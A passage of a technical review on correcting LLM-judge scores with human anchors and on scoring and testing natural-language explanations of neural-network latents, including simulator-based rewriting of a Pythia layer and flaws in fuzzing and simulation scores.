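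The scores from the judges that Subasic and colleagues tested carried some information, since a correlation of 0.494 is well above zero. But it is also just below 0.5, the correlation above which matched scores have lower squared error than giving every answer the average score. The comparison is rough, because the threshold applies to a different kind of correlation and 0.494 is a median over very different datasets. Still, for a typical group, the published results don't show whether the corrected score for a single answer is better than a constant.

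Sahoo and colleagues reported a constant prediction as a baseline. They used Prometheus, a model trained for grading, to judge summaries rated from 1 to 7. Their regression on the judge's score and written evaluation reduced the squared error from 6.35 to 2.63. Always predicting the average rating reduced it to 2.87, which is 93% of that improvement without using the judge.

| Judge and dataset | Raw judge | Fitted | Always the average | Share of the improvement a constant achieves |
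|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, summaries | 6.35 | 2.63 | 2.87 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 91% |
| Prometheus, HelpSteer2 | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 77% |

The fitted scores beat the constant every time, by 6% to 12%. These judges are older and weaker than GPT-5, so the shares for a current model could be much lower. HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, is also one of the five datasets in the comparison of 17 corrections. Always predicting the average helpfulness rating there gave an absolute error of 0.99, so a constant isn't a strong baseline everywhere.

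### The case for matching the distribution

Subasic and colleagues have good reason to look beyond absolute error. A correction can achieve a low error by pulling every score towards the average, but the scores are then distributed differently from human ratings. Wasserstein distance detects this difference. In their tests, isotonic regression and Platt scaling both reduced the absolute error but moved the distribution of scores further from the human one.

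The choice of correction matters when counting very bad answers. In the example with a correlation of 0.45, humans gave ten answers a 1. Quantile normalization also gives ten answers a 1, but the lowest score from the paired fit is 2.6.

The trouble is that Wasserstein distance has the opposite blind spot. Compare two sets of scores for the same 100 answers, neither of which contains any information about them:

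| | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 for every answer | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| The human scores, assigned at random | 1.36 | 0 |

Someone who chooses a correction by its distance from the human distribution would pick the random scores and consider them perfect. Their absolute error of 1.36 is only a weak warning sign, because it is not obviously bad unless the reader knows that a constant score has an error of 1.20.

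Pulling a weak judge's scores towards the average also keeps the squared error on individual answers low. If a team's corrected scores bunch around 3.8, that is useful evidence that the judge is weak, and the team shouldn't stretch the scores out to improve the histogram. If it also wants to count very bad answers, it needs a separate estimate.

### Can a corrected small judge replace a large one?

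Subasic and colleagues conclude that with enough well-chosen anchors, a small, cheap judge can replace a much larger one. Averaged over all the corrections, GPT-OSS-20b's absolute error came within 0.023 of GPT-5's, closing 84% of the original gap. Qwen3-30b's came within 0.072, closing 70%.

Two judges can have similar errors after correction and still differ greatly in how well they rank answers. Suppose a large judge has the right average and a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings, while a small judge has a correlation of 0.3 and scores answers 1 point too high on average. If all the spreads equal 1, their mean squared errors are 0.80 and 2.40. Regression lowers these to 0.64 and 0.91, which closes 83% of the gap, but the small judge's correlation is still half the large judge's. The gap shrinks because regression removes the small judge's 1-point offset, which caused most of it, and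 moves both judges' scores closer to the average human rating.

The reported rank correlation is pooled over methods and datasets, so it can't show whether GPT-OSS-20b ranks answers as well as GPT-5. The substitution seems reasonable for tracking an average. For best-of-N, a team should first compare the two judges' raw rank correlations on the same answers, which requires no correction.

The result also doesn't hold for very small models. After correction, Llama 3.2 1B's error was still 0.324 higher than GPT-5's. For Qwen3.5 2B, the gap grew from 0.082 to 0.197, although up to 20% of its outputs caused processing errors, which may explain part of the change.

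### How many human ratings a correction needs

The choice of correction depends on how good the judge is and how flexible the correction is. Mukherjee and colleagues tested affine maps on two fine-tuned judges of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They fitted the maps to between 5 and 160 human-rated items, then measured how well the corrected scores correlated with human ratings on the remaining items.

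| Anchors | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| No correction | 0.136 | 0.154 |

With fewer than about 40 anchors, the 95% interval included zero, and the corrected scores were worse than the raw ones. A single affine map with a positive slope would have left the correlation unchanged, but the team fitted a separate map for each of four rubrics and pooled the results. A map fitted to a few noisy pairs can also have a negative slope, which reverses the judge's ranking. For a judge with a true correlation of 0.15, the chance of a negative slope is about one in three with 10 anchors, 18% with 40 and 3% with 160. For a judge with a correlation of 0.5, it is only about 7% with 10 anchors, so the figure of 40 applies to weak judges and is not a general minimum.

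Morandi studied a much better judge, with a correlation of 0.9, made by adding a known bias and noise to GPT-4's ratings. A linear correction reduced the absolute error from 0.74 to 0.36 with 100 anchors and did no better with 1,500. A small neural network, which can fit curves, had an error of 0.34 with 100 anchors and 0.32 with 1,500. The linear result held over 50 repetitions with new random noise, but Morandi ran the neural network only once, so its small advantage at 100 anchors could be chance.

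More complicated corrections need more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) compares ways of combining scores from up to seven judges. One method learns a separate value for every combination of scores, but most combinations hardly ever occur in a small set of labeled examples. Simpler methods had a lower squared error than this method in 16 of 20 tests on real data, and the difference was clear in 11 of those. The more complicated method did well only on artificial data where the right answer depended on six judges jointly and there were enough labels to cover the combinations.

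Quantile normalization seems to need very few labels. On SummEval, Subasic and colleagues' method came within 5% of the reference error using roughly 1% of the fitting data, about 11 ratings per group. But a few ratings are also enough to identify the most common score and predict it every time, so needing few labels isn't evidence that a method makes good use of the judge's scores.

Quantile normalization can also be unstable on a coarse scale. In the example with 100 answers, the judge gives 10% of answers a 3, and humans give 10% a 1. If even slightly fewer than 10% of the ratings in a human sample are 1s, the percentile of the judge's 3s falls in the range of the human 3s, and the corrected score for all of those answers jumps from 1 to 3. This happens in 45% of random samples of 100 human ratings.

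Checking whether the corrected scores are accurate requires the largest anchor sets. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.70 with 40 anchors, from 0.34 to 0.63 with 100, and from 0.42 to 0.57 with 400. A team with 100 anchors can therefore remove an offset but may still not know whether its matched scores are more accurate than a constant.

Anchors also don't transfer well between tasks. Every method Subasic and colleagues tested did badly on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric. They recommend a separate correction for each attribute or rubric.

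### When a paired fit damages the ranking

Paired fits have their own risks. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that picks a jury for each text from a pool of ten judge models. In a side experiment, they applied isotonic regression to every judge's scores. They measured how closely each judge's ranking matched the human ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings order every pair of texts the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

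The jury's tau rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for judging whether answers were grounded in their sources, but fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for judging whether summaries were complete. The taus of individual judges changed more. On one set of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tau fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because the correction turned many of its 5s into 4s, which made them indistinguishable from other 4s.

After correction, all of a judge's scores sometimes collapsed to one value. This happened to five of the ten judges on one dataset, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a tau of 0.32 before correction. Isotonic regression should give at least two different values for a judge with some ranking ability, so the team probably rounded the results to whole scores. In the 100-answer example, rounding would turn the useful values 2.6 and 3.4 both into 3. Keeping the decimals avoids this and has no drawback.

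Regressions with extra features can also damage the ranking by reordering answers. Sahoo and colleagues trained their regression to reduce squared error, which doesn't reward a correct order. The fitted scores had a lower rank correlation with human ratings than the raw judge's scores on summaries (0.29 against 0.32 for Prometheus), but a higher one on HelpSteer2 (0.24 against 0.15).

### Which correction for which use

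Whatever the use, the team should first draw anchors at random from the items it wants to score, and keep some of them out of the fitting. It can then use these held-out anchors to compare the judge with a constant and measure the judge's correlation with human ratings. Morandi suggests flagging a judge as useless if there is more than a 5% chance that the slope of the linear fit is below 0.3. The correlation is a better criterion, because the slope also depends on the spread of the scores. If human ratings are twice as spread out as the judge's, a slope of 0.3 means a correlation of only 0.15.

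Raw scores are the right choice for **ranking answers or systems**. No correction that uses the score alone can improve the order of individual answers, and rounding or ties can make it worse. In a comparison of two chatbots' average scores, a constant offset cancels out, and an affine map with a positive slope keeps the order. Quantile normalization can change the order of the averages because it may stretch one part of the scale more than another.

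If the size of the difference between two systems matters, the anchors have to include answers from both. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human rater's did. Almost all of the disagreement between judge and rater was about the raw decompiler output rather than the refined code. Subtracting the same offset from both sets of the judge's scores would not change the inflated difference.

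To report an average score, evaluators can measure the judge's average offset on paired anchors and subtract it. This can work very well when the judge's errors mostly go in one direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 12 grading criteria on which judges fell far short of the human reference. After the best constant shift, the results ranged from 1.1 points below the reference to 13.8 points above it. That shift was chosen in hindsight, so one estimated from a new anchor set would do somewhat worse.

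Matching the judge's whole distribution to the anchors is pointless here if the anchors come from the same population, because the corrected average is just the average of the human ratings, which the team already had. A fitted map becomes useful when the team keeps it fixed and applies it to new answers, provided the judge's bias hasn't changed.

The reported uncertainty has to include the uncertainty from the anchors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that once a judge has scored a very large test set, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of human labels used for the correction. It also identifies when a corrected judge gives a more precise average than the human labels alone. In the 100-answer example, averaging the 100 human ratings and ignoring the judge gives a standard error of 0.13. With 100 anchors and a very large number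 of judge scores, the standard error is 0.07 for the judge that ranks perfectly, 0.12 for the one with a correlation of 0.45 and 0.15 for the useless one, so using the useless judge makes the average less precise.

**Reporting how many answers are bad.** Quantile normalization is better than a paired fit for estimating the share of bad answers, provided the map comes from earlier data and stays fixed. The estimate is right only if the judge's behaviour and the relationship between its scores and quality haven't changed since then. A fresh sample of human ratings is safer when the team can afford one.

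Evaluators who need to decide single cases should use a paired fit, keep the decimals in the corrected scores, and start with a straight line unless they have many hundreds of anchors. If the decision is whether to reject an answer, they should fit the probability that a human would reject it and choose the cut-off according to how serious each kind of mistake is. They should then test the fitted scores against a constant on held-out anchors. If the scores aren't clearly better, a human rater or a better judge should decide the individual cases instead.

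## Quantile-normalized activations in a language model rewritten from explanations

Human ratings are scarce and noisy, so it is hard to tell how far to trust a corrected judge score. Simulators, which predict a network's activations from explanations, are easier to check because the true activations are available for every token. Researchers can also replace the real activations with a simulator's predictions and see how well the network still works. When Paulo and Belrose did this in January 2025, the same explanations looked harmful, worthless or somewhat useful depending on the method used to correct the predictions.

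### The pipeline

An explanation of a latent can sound right and still be too vague to use. Paulo and Belrose proposed a demanding test of explanations, based on whether a simulator that reads them can replace part of the network. If this worked for every layer, people could rewrite a whole language model in readable sentences.

They tried it on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder to imitate that layer's feedforward network, the part that processes each token separately:

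$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x+b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Here *x* is the input to the feedforward network. The encoder ($W_1$ and $b_1$) computes a value for each of 32,768 latents, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder ($W_2$) turns these 32 activations into an output. $W_{\text{skip}}$ maps *x* linearly to the output, bypassing the latents.

The simulator replaces only the encoder:

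1. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a one-sentence explanation.
2. Llama 3 8B reads the explanation and a new text, and predicts how strongly the latent should fire on the last token. The prompt asks for a rating from 0 to 9, although the main text of the paper gives the range as zero to ten.
3. The latent's own quantile map, whose target is its true activations on 10 million tokens, converts the prediction into an activation.
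4. TopK keeps the 32 largest activations, the decoder computes the output, and Pythia predicts the next token.

Testing 10,000 prompts took 327 million Llama predictions, although each prompt tested only one token. Each test measures the change in Pythia's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Paulo and Belrose report the median absolute change because the loss changes enormously on a few prompts, so their figures barely reflect the worst failures.

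Replacing the feedforward network with the transcoder, even using its true activations, raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data, so a perfect simulator of those activations could do no better.

### Why the raw predictions fail

On a typical token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not. A simulator with 99% specificity would flag about 327 inactive latents as active, ten times the number that should be. The measured specificity was only around 80%.

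| Specificity | Inactive latents flagged per token | Share of flagged latents that are active, if the simulator misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

TopK lets only 32 latents reach the decoder, but it selects them from a pool that includes thousands of false alarms. The prompt told the simulator, Llama, that most tokens have no relation to the explanation and that low ratings should be more common than high ones, but this didn't solve the problem either.

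EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, found the same problem in a companion study of Gemma 2 9B. The study used a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 latents, of which about 50 were active at a time. The simulator's AUROC was 0.82, which means that 18% of inactive latents, or nearly 24,000, outranked a typical active one. When the team applied base-rate thresholding, raising the cut-off until only about 50 latents were flagged, the total was right but usually none of the flagged latents was active.

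A simulator almost nine times larger raised sensitivity only from 42% to 44%. Giving the original simulator each explanation's score from earlier tests raised sensitivity to 57% or 58%. Both simulators are old, so a current model might predict activations better from the same explanations.

### What normalization does to a rare latent

An average latent fires on one token in 1,024. Its true activation is zero up to about the 99.9th percentile, so the quantile map turns all but the highest 0.1% of the simulator's predictions into zeros. This removes most false alarms, but it also removes correct predictions outside that top 0.1%. Paulo and Belrose found that specificity rose and sensitivity fell as a result.

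The rise in specificity is no evidence that the explanations are good. After normalization, the simulator flags about 32 latents per token. If its sensitivity is *s*, then 32*s* of them are right and 32(1 − *s*) are wrong, so

$$\text{specificity} = 1-\frac{32(1-s)}{32{,}736} \ge 99.9\%$$

Random numbers would also pass this threshold, but their sensitivity would be about 0.1%, or one correct latent every 32 tokens. Sensitivity is therefore the measure to use.

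As with the harmful messages earlier, predicting zero for everything is a hard baseline to beat, because every missed latent also means a false alarm. If all active latents are equally strong and their decoder directions are at right angles, the normalized simulator's output is closer to the truth than zero only if it correctly predicts more than half of them.

In practice the requirement may be less strict, because strong latents matter more and are easier to identify. EleutherAI found that keeping only the strongest 20% of active latents, at their true values, brought Gemma's predictions roughly as close to the original as the full autoencoder did. But the simulator was bad at predicting how strongly an active latent fires. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values, far below the 0.5 that matched scores need to beat a constant.

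### Results with different corrections

| What replaces the latents' activations | Performance of the patched model |
|---|---|
| True activations | Like a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data |
| Raw predictions | Like a model that has barely been trained |
| Predictions normalized to 10 million other tokens | Like a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data, about the same as setting the output to zero |
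| Predictions normalized to the true activations on the test prompts | Better than setting the output to zero |

Normalization greatly improves the raw predictions, but much of the improvement may not come from the explanations. Llama's scale from 0 to 9 has no fixed relation to the units of an activation, and normalization converts the units. It also switches off thousands of latents. Both changes require only the activation frequencies and strengths, which the normalizer takes from the transcoder.

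Partial rewriting weakly suggests that the explanations contain information. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the latents, replacing a random selection did more damage than zeroing. Replacing latents whose explanations had scored well did less damage than replacing a random selection, but these latents may also differ in how often they fire or how much the network depends on them. Repeating the experiment with a sparse autoencoder gave similar overall results.

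### What the normalizer knew about the test prompts

In the last row of the table, the normalizer had access to part of the answer, namely how many of the test prompts each latent fired on and how strongly, but not which ones. With a single test prompt, the target distribution would consist of one value, the true activation, and normalization would return it whatever the simulator had predicted.

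With 10,000 prompts the leak is much smaller, but it doesn't disappear. A latent that fires once per 10,000 tokens has a 37% chance of never firing on those prompts. If it never fires, the normalizer sets all predictions for that latent to zero, which makes them correct regardless of the explanation.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference between the last two rows to sample size. They expect that, with predictions on 100,000 prompts, the two target distributions would give similar results and the rewritten model would beat zeroing. They did not test this because of the cost.

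Sample size probably matters, because for an average latent only about ten of 10,000 predictions fall in the part of the map that gives a nonzero activation. With 1,000 prompts, only about one does, and performance was much worse. The highest predictions may also hurt performance. If the map uses the ordinary definition of a percentile, the highest prediction for each latent becomes the largest activation found in 10 million tokens, even if the latent never fires on the test prompts. That adds about three such activations per prompt with 10,000 prompts and 33 with 1,000, the latter being enough to fill every place in TopK.

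But the leak also shrinks as the sample grows, so the two results could converge because the one without the leak improves or because the one with it gets worse. The improvement between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts supports the first possibility, so sample size plausibly explains part of the gap. The claim that explanations would beat zeroing is still a forecast, because that improvement doesn't show where the result without the leak would end up.

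Researchers could separate the two effects by taking the target distribution from 10,000 different prompts, which would give a sample of the same size with no information about the test set. If the rewritten model still beats zeroing, the leak didn't cause the advantage. This test requires no new Llama predictions, only true activations, which take very little compute to collect.

### Zero as a baseline

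When every latent in Paulo and Belrose's transcoder is inactive, the shortcut still makes the output $W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2$, which may preserve a useful part of what the feedforward network does. But Paulo and Belrose treat an output of zero as equivalent to predicting that every latent is inactive. The rewritten model keeps the shortcut, so a fair baseline has to keep it too.

Zero can also be a harmful value in itself. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from replacing a component's activation: *deletion*, which removes information the network needs, and *spoofing*, which inserts false information or a value so unusual that later layers respond erratically. A baseline for "no information" should delete the information with as little spoofing as possible.

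They therefore replace the component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. No random replacement that ignores the text can do better on average, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and none of those is lower than the best constant's. For the median component of GPT-2 small, on a task of working out which name completes a sentence, replacing the component with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero and 33% as much as replacing it with its average activation.

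These percentages come from one narrow task and may not apply to Pythia's sixth layer. Still, a rewritten model that does better than zero might do worse than a constant that contains no information about the text. The average activation is an easy improvement over zero as a baseline. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the average when removing an attention head because this keeps the head's average output in place.

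### The missing control: shuffled explanations

None of these baselines separates the information in the explanations from the information in the activation frequencies. For that, the experiment needs a run with the wrong explanations and the same normalization:

1. Randomly reassign the explanations among latents that fire about equally often, so that broad explanations stay with frequent latents.
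2. Give each latent the raw predictions for its new explanation. Llama sees only the explanation, its quality score and the text, so these predictions already exist and researchers just have to swap them.
3. Refit each latent's quantile map. The target is still that latent's own true distribution.
4. Apply TopK, patch the activations into Pythia and measure the loss on the same prompts.
5. Repeat with several random reassignments, for both target distributions.

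The only substantial cost is running Pythia 160M again. The share of the possible improvement that comes from the explanations is then

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{real}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{true}}}$$

where *L* is the average loss with shuffled explanations, real explanations or true activations. The result is 0 if the explanations add nothing and 1 if they work as well as the true activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the same kind of scale for reconstructed activations, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

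If the shuffled run matches the real one, the activation frequencies explain everything normalization achieved. The shuffled run seems more likely to do worse than zeroing, since it would activate the wrong latents at full strength. In that case, the real explanations contain useful information even though they only match zeroing, and Paulo and Belrose's verdict is too harsh. For the leaked target, if the shuffled run also beats zeroing, the favourable result isn't evidence for the explanations.

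A stricter control would keep the explanations but shuffle each latent's predictions across prompts, using a different random order for each latent. This removes all information about the text but preserves each latent's distribution. It resembles the resampling in *Causal scrubbing*, which replaces a component's activation with the one from a randomly selected input.

Controls like these are practical. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) compares activations translated from another model with scale-corrected versions, random vectors of the same length, shuffled translations and zeros. All of them, including the scale-corrected versions, did much worse than the unmodified model, so a wrong scale could not have been the only problem.

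They can also change the conclusion. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that sparse autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values nearly matched fully trained ones. On a test of causal editing, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

### Scale matching in ablation scoring

Researchers had faced the problem of scale before. Bills and colleagues introduced *ablation scoring* in 2023, which replaces one neuron's activations with simulated ones and measures how much the network's output changes. As Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains, the score compares this change with the effect of replacing the neuron by its average activation:

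$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{change with simulated activations}}{\text{change with the average activation}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. The simulated values have to be in the right units, so Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, replace each raw prediction *s* with *cs* + *d*. They compare two ways of choosing the constants. The formula from Bills and colleagues is

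$$c=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s},\qquad d=\mu_a-c\,\mu_s$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the averages and standard deviations of the true activations *a* and the predictions *s*, and *ρ* is their correlation. This is ordinary linear regression, so a useless explanation scores 0.

The alternative is to search for the constants that maximize the ablation score. Oikarinen and Weng did this on one set of images and calculated the final scores on another. The search raised the scores of five methods for explaining neurons in an image classifier by 15% to 49% but did not change the methods' ranking. Ablation scores are therefore not directly comparable between studies that choose the constants differently.

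The scores were very low either way. The best method scored 0.060 with regression and 0.073 with the search, although its predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations. This is mostly because regression leaves errors with a standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times that of the true activations, where $\rho$ is the correlation. If the change in the output is proportional to the error, the score is $1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 0.075 at a correlation of 0.38.

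### Later attempts

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Pythia experiment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The team trained both copies together to minimize squared reconstruction error.

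This approach replaces distribution matching with a paired fit. The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance, relative to always predicting the average activation. That is far better than only matching a zero baseline, but the task is also easier in one respect. The describing model is given the activation before it writes the description, whereas explanations in the Pythia experiment are used to predict activations on texts that were not available when the explanations were written.

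A description can also be false even when it reconstructs the activation well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that good reconstruction only shows that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found many false claims in the descriptions. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

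Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, applied a similar method to the total change in activations between the first and last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The reconstructions explained 50% of the variance in this change. But when Hao used them to predict the next token, the top prediction matched the original model's only 29.5% of the time.

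## Scoring explanations of neurons and latents

Patching simulated activations into a network takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on how researchers rescale the predictions. Most studies instead test how well an explanation predicts where a neuron or latent fires, which takes less computation. The usual scores don't depend on the predictions' scale, so rescaling can't raise them, but they can still be high for reasons that have little to do with the explanation.

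### Simulation scoring

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, and to score the explanations. GPT-4 first wrote an explanation from texts on which the neuron fired. It then used the explanation to simulate the neuron's activation on every token of a set of texts. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

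The score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens of all the texts together. If $a_{st}$ is the true activation on token *t* of sequence *s* (a short passage of text) and $\hat a_{st}$ is the prediction, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Adding a constant to every prediction also adds it to their average, so the differences in the formula stay the same. Multiplying every prediction by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by that number. OpenAI's method calibrates the simulator with a linear fit, but Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that this step leaves the score unchanged whenever the fitted slope is positive. A curved correction such as quantile normalization can change the score. For example, if the true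 activations and the predictions are both 0, 1 and 2, squaring the predictions lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.96.

Ignoring scale makes sense when a simulator answers on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10, but it also hides the overprediction that ruined the rewritten Pythia model.

The choice of texts also affects the score. A typical latent fires so rarely that a small random sample might contain no activations. Researchers therefore usually combine random texts with those that have the highest activations, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. A simulator can then get a good score by recognizing which texts belong to the high-activation group.

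### Right passage, wrong token

Suppose a latent fires throughout passage A, most strongly on the second and fourth tokens, and never fires in passage B. The table compares three simulators.

| | Passage A | Passage B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True activations | 2, 6, 2, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| Knows only each passage's average | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.82 |
| Right passage, wrong tokens | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
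| Right tokens, same average for both passages | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.58 |

The simulator that finds the right tokens scores lowest, and the one that treats all tokens in a passage alike scores highest.

Chen splits the correlation into a part from differences within sequences and a part from differences between them:

$$r=\underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}}_{\text{within sequences}}+\underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta}_{\text{between sequences}}$$

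Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each sequence's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted sequence averages, weighted by length. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between sequences, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. In the example, $\eta^2$ is two thirds. The simulator with the wrong tokens has $r_w=0$ and $r_b=1$, so its whole score of 0.67 comes from the between-sequence part. The simulator with the right tokens has $r_w=1$ and $\hat\eta=0$, so it scores only $\sqrt{1/3}=0.58$.

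A simulator that gives every token in a sequence the same value can score at most *η*, which it reaches if it uses each sequence's true average. For 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, *η* averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. No real simulator has access to the true averages, so 0.288 is an upper limit for sequence-level prediction, and it would be unfair to treat it as a rival method's score.

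A much cruder rule also beats GPT-4. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating sequences first, and the rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else. It scores 0.227, compared with GPT-4's 0.160, and does better on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it couldn't have used it. Its within-sequence correlation averaged 0.143, so it had some ability to pick out the right tokens, but nobody could tell this from its score alone.

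Chen doesn't consider credit for differences between sequences a defect, because an explanation that correctly names the kind of text a neuron responds to deserves some credit. But this credit affects comparisons between simulators. Chen ran the same test with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of generating text. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4, and 0.027 of this lead came from differences between sequences. When Chen used rank correlation instead, Jev no longer led, scoring 0.074 to GPT-4's 0.083.

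### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should mainly help a reader tell where a latent is active and where it isn't. Latents fire so rarely that predicting a typical activation where the latent is active, and zero elsewhere, could capture most of the variation. They proposed two scores based on this idea, both of which take less computation than simulation:

- In *detection*, a language model reads the explanation and a text, and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in that text.
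- In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text carry marks, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

An explanation that names the right tokens but not the contexts in which they matter can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so running both is useful.

Chen reports fuzzing results as *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random answers score 0.5. This measure doesn't depend on prevalence, so a high fuzzing score doesn't mean that a simulator could replace the latent. A scorer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but the raw predictions in the Pythia experiment failed with a specificity of about 80%.

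### Scoring well without reading the explanation

The way researchers build test items can also reveal the answers. Chen measured this with *explanation-free rules*, which use features such as the number of marked tokens, but not the explanation or the text.

The main test used fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents and their scores. A typical run has 20 texts on which the latent fires and five on which it doesn't. In the active texts, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In each inactive text, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in the average active text. Since many active tokens fall below the 30% cut-off, inactive texts for GPT-2 small had 3.6 marks on average, while active texts had 1.9.

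| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the explanation | 0.838 |
| Counting marks, given the number on inactive texts | 0.969 |
| Counting marks without that number | 0.905 |
| Checking whether the middle token has a mark | 0.979 |

These results cover 1,001 runs on 500 latents. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with the scoring software, which also reproduced the stored order of the texts in every run. The 0.969 rule has an unfair advantage, because the software calculates the number of marks on inactive texts from the true activations. Chen had already seen the data when he came up with the rule that doesn't need this number, but he then tested it unchanged on 500 other latents, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the difference was too uncertain to tell which did better.

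The language models mostly don't seem to have used these clues. Chen gave the inactive texts marks with the same distribution as those on active texts, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499 and the middle-token rule's to 0.494. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. This is a good use of distribution matching because it removes a clue from the test items without adjusting the scores.

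Gemini 2.0 Flash is a less clear case. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active text when the middle token had no mark. It may have relied on the clue, but such texts could also be harder to judge. Llama's rate was only 4 points lower on the same texts, which could be due to chance.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation on the same items, and the score from a shuffled explanation does not. The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, even if the language models were using the explanations properly.

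### Testing simulators on random windows

The texts stored for GPT-2 small also let a simulator guess where a latent is most active without using the explanation. They are 17 tokens long, and software cut them so that the strongest activation is in the middle. For 500 latents, activation peaked on the ninth token in 91.3% of the active texts. Chen trained a small model on these texts without any explanations, and it scored 0.438 on new latents, 83% of its score with explanations.

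Chen therefore built a cleaner test for 49 latents, using 64-token windows cut so that the peak activation could fall anywhere in the window. Most latents had five active windows and five random ones.

| | Stored texts | Random windows |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the middle token | 0.72 | 0.003 |
| Jev, real explanation | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real explanation | 0.386 | 0.194 |
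| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | | 0.019 |

On the stored texts, both simulators did worse than a rule that always picks the middle. On the random windows, that rule was useless, and both simulators did far better with the real explanation than with a shuffled one. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from differences within sequences, so Jev was finding the right tokens. These results are strong evidence that simulation scores can measure what an explanation says, at least for some simulators. On OpenAI's neurons, however, two small open models of the same type as Jev did no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones.

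A further experiment suggests that Jev's score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 because of the length of the windows rather than the loss of the middle-token clue. Cutting the windows from 64 tokens to 17 raised the score by 0.084, while centring them on the peak lowered it by 0.006.

### Are the rankings wrong too?

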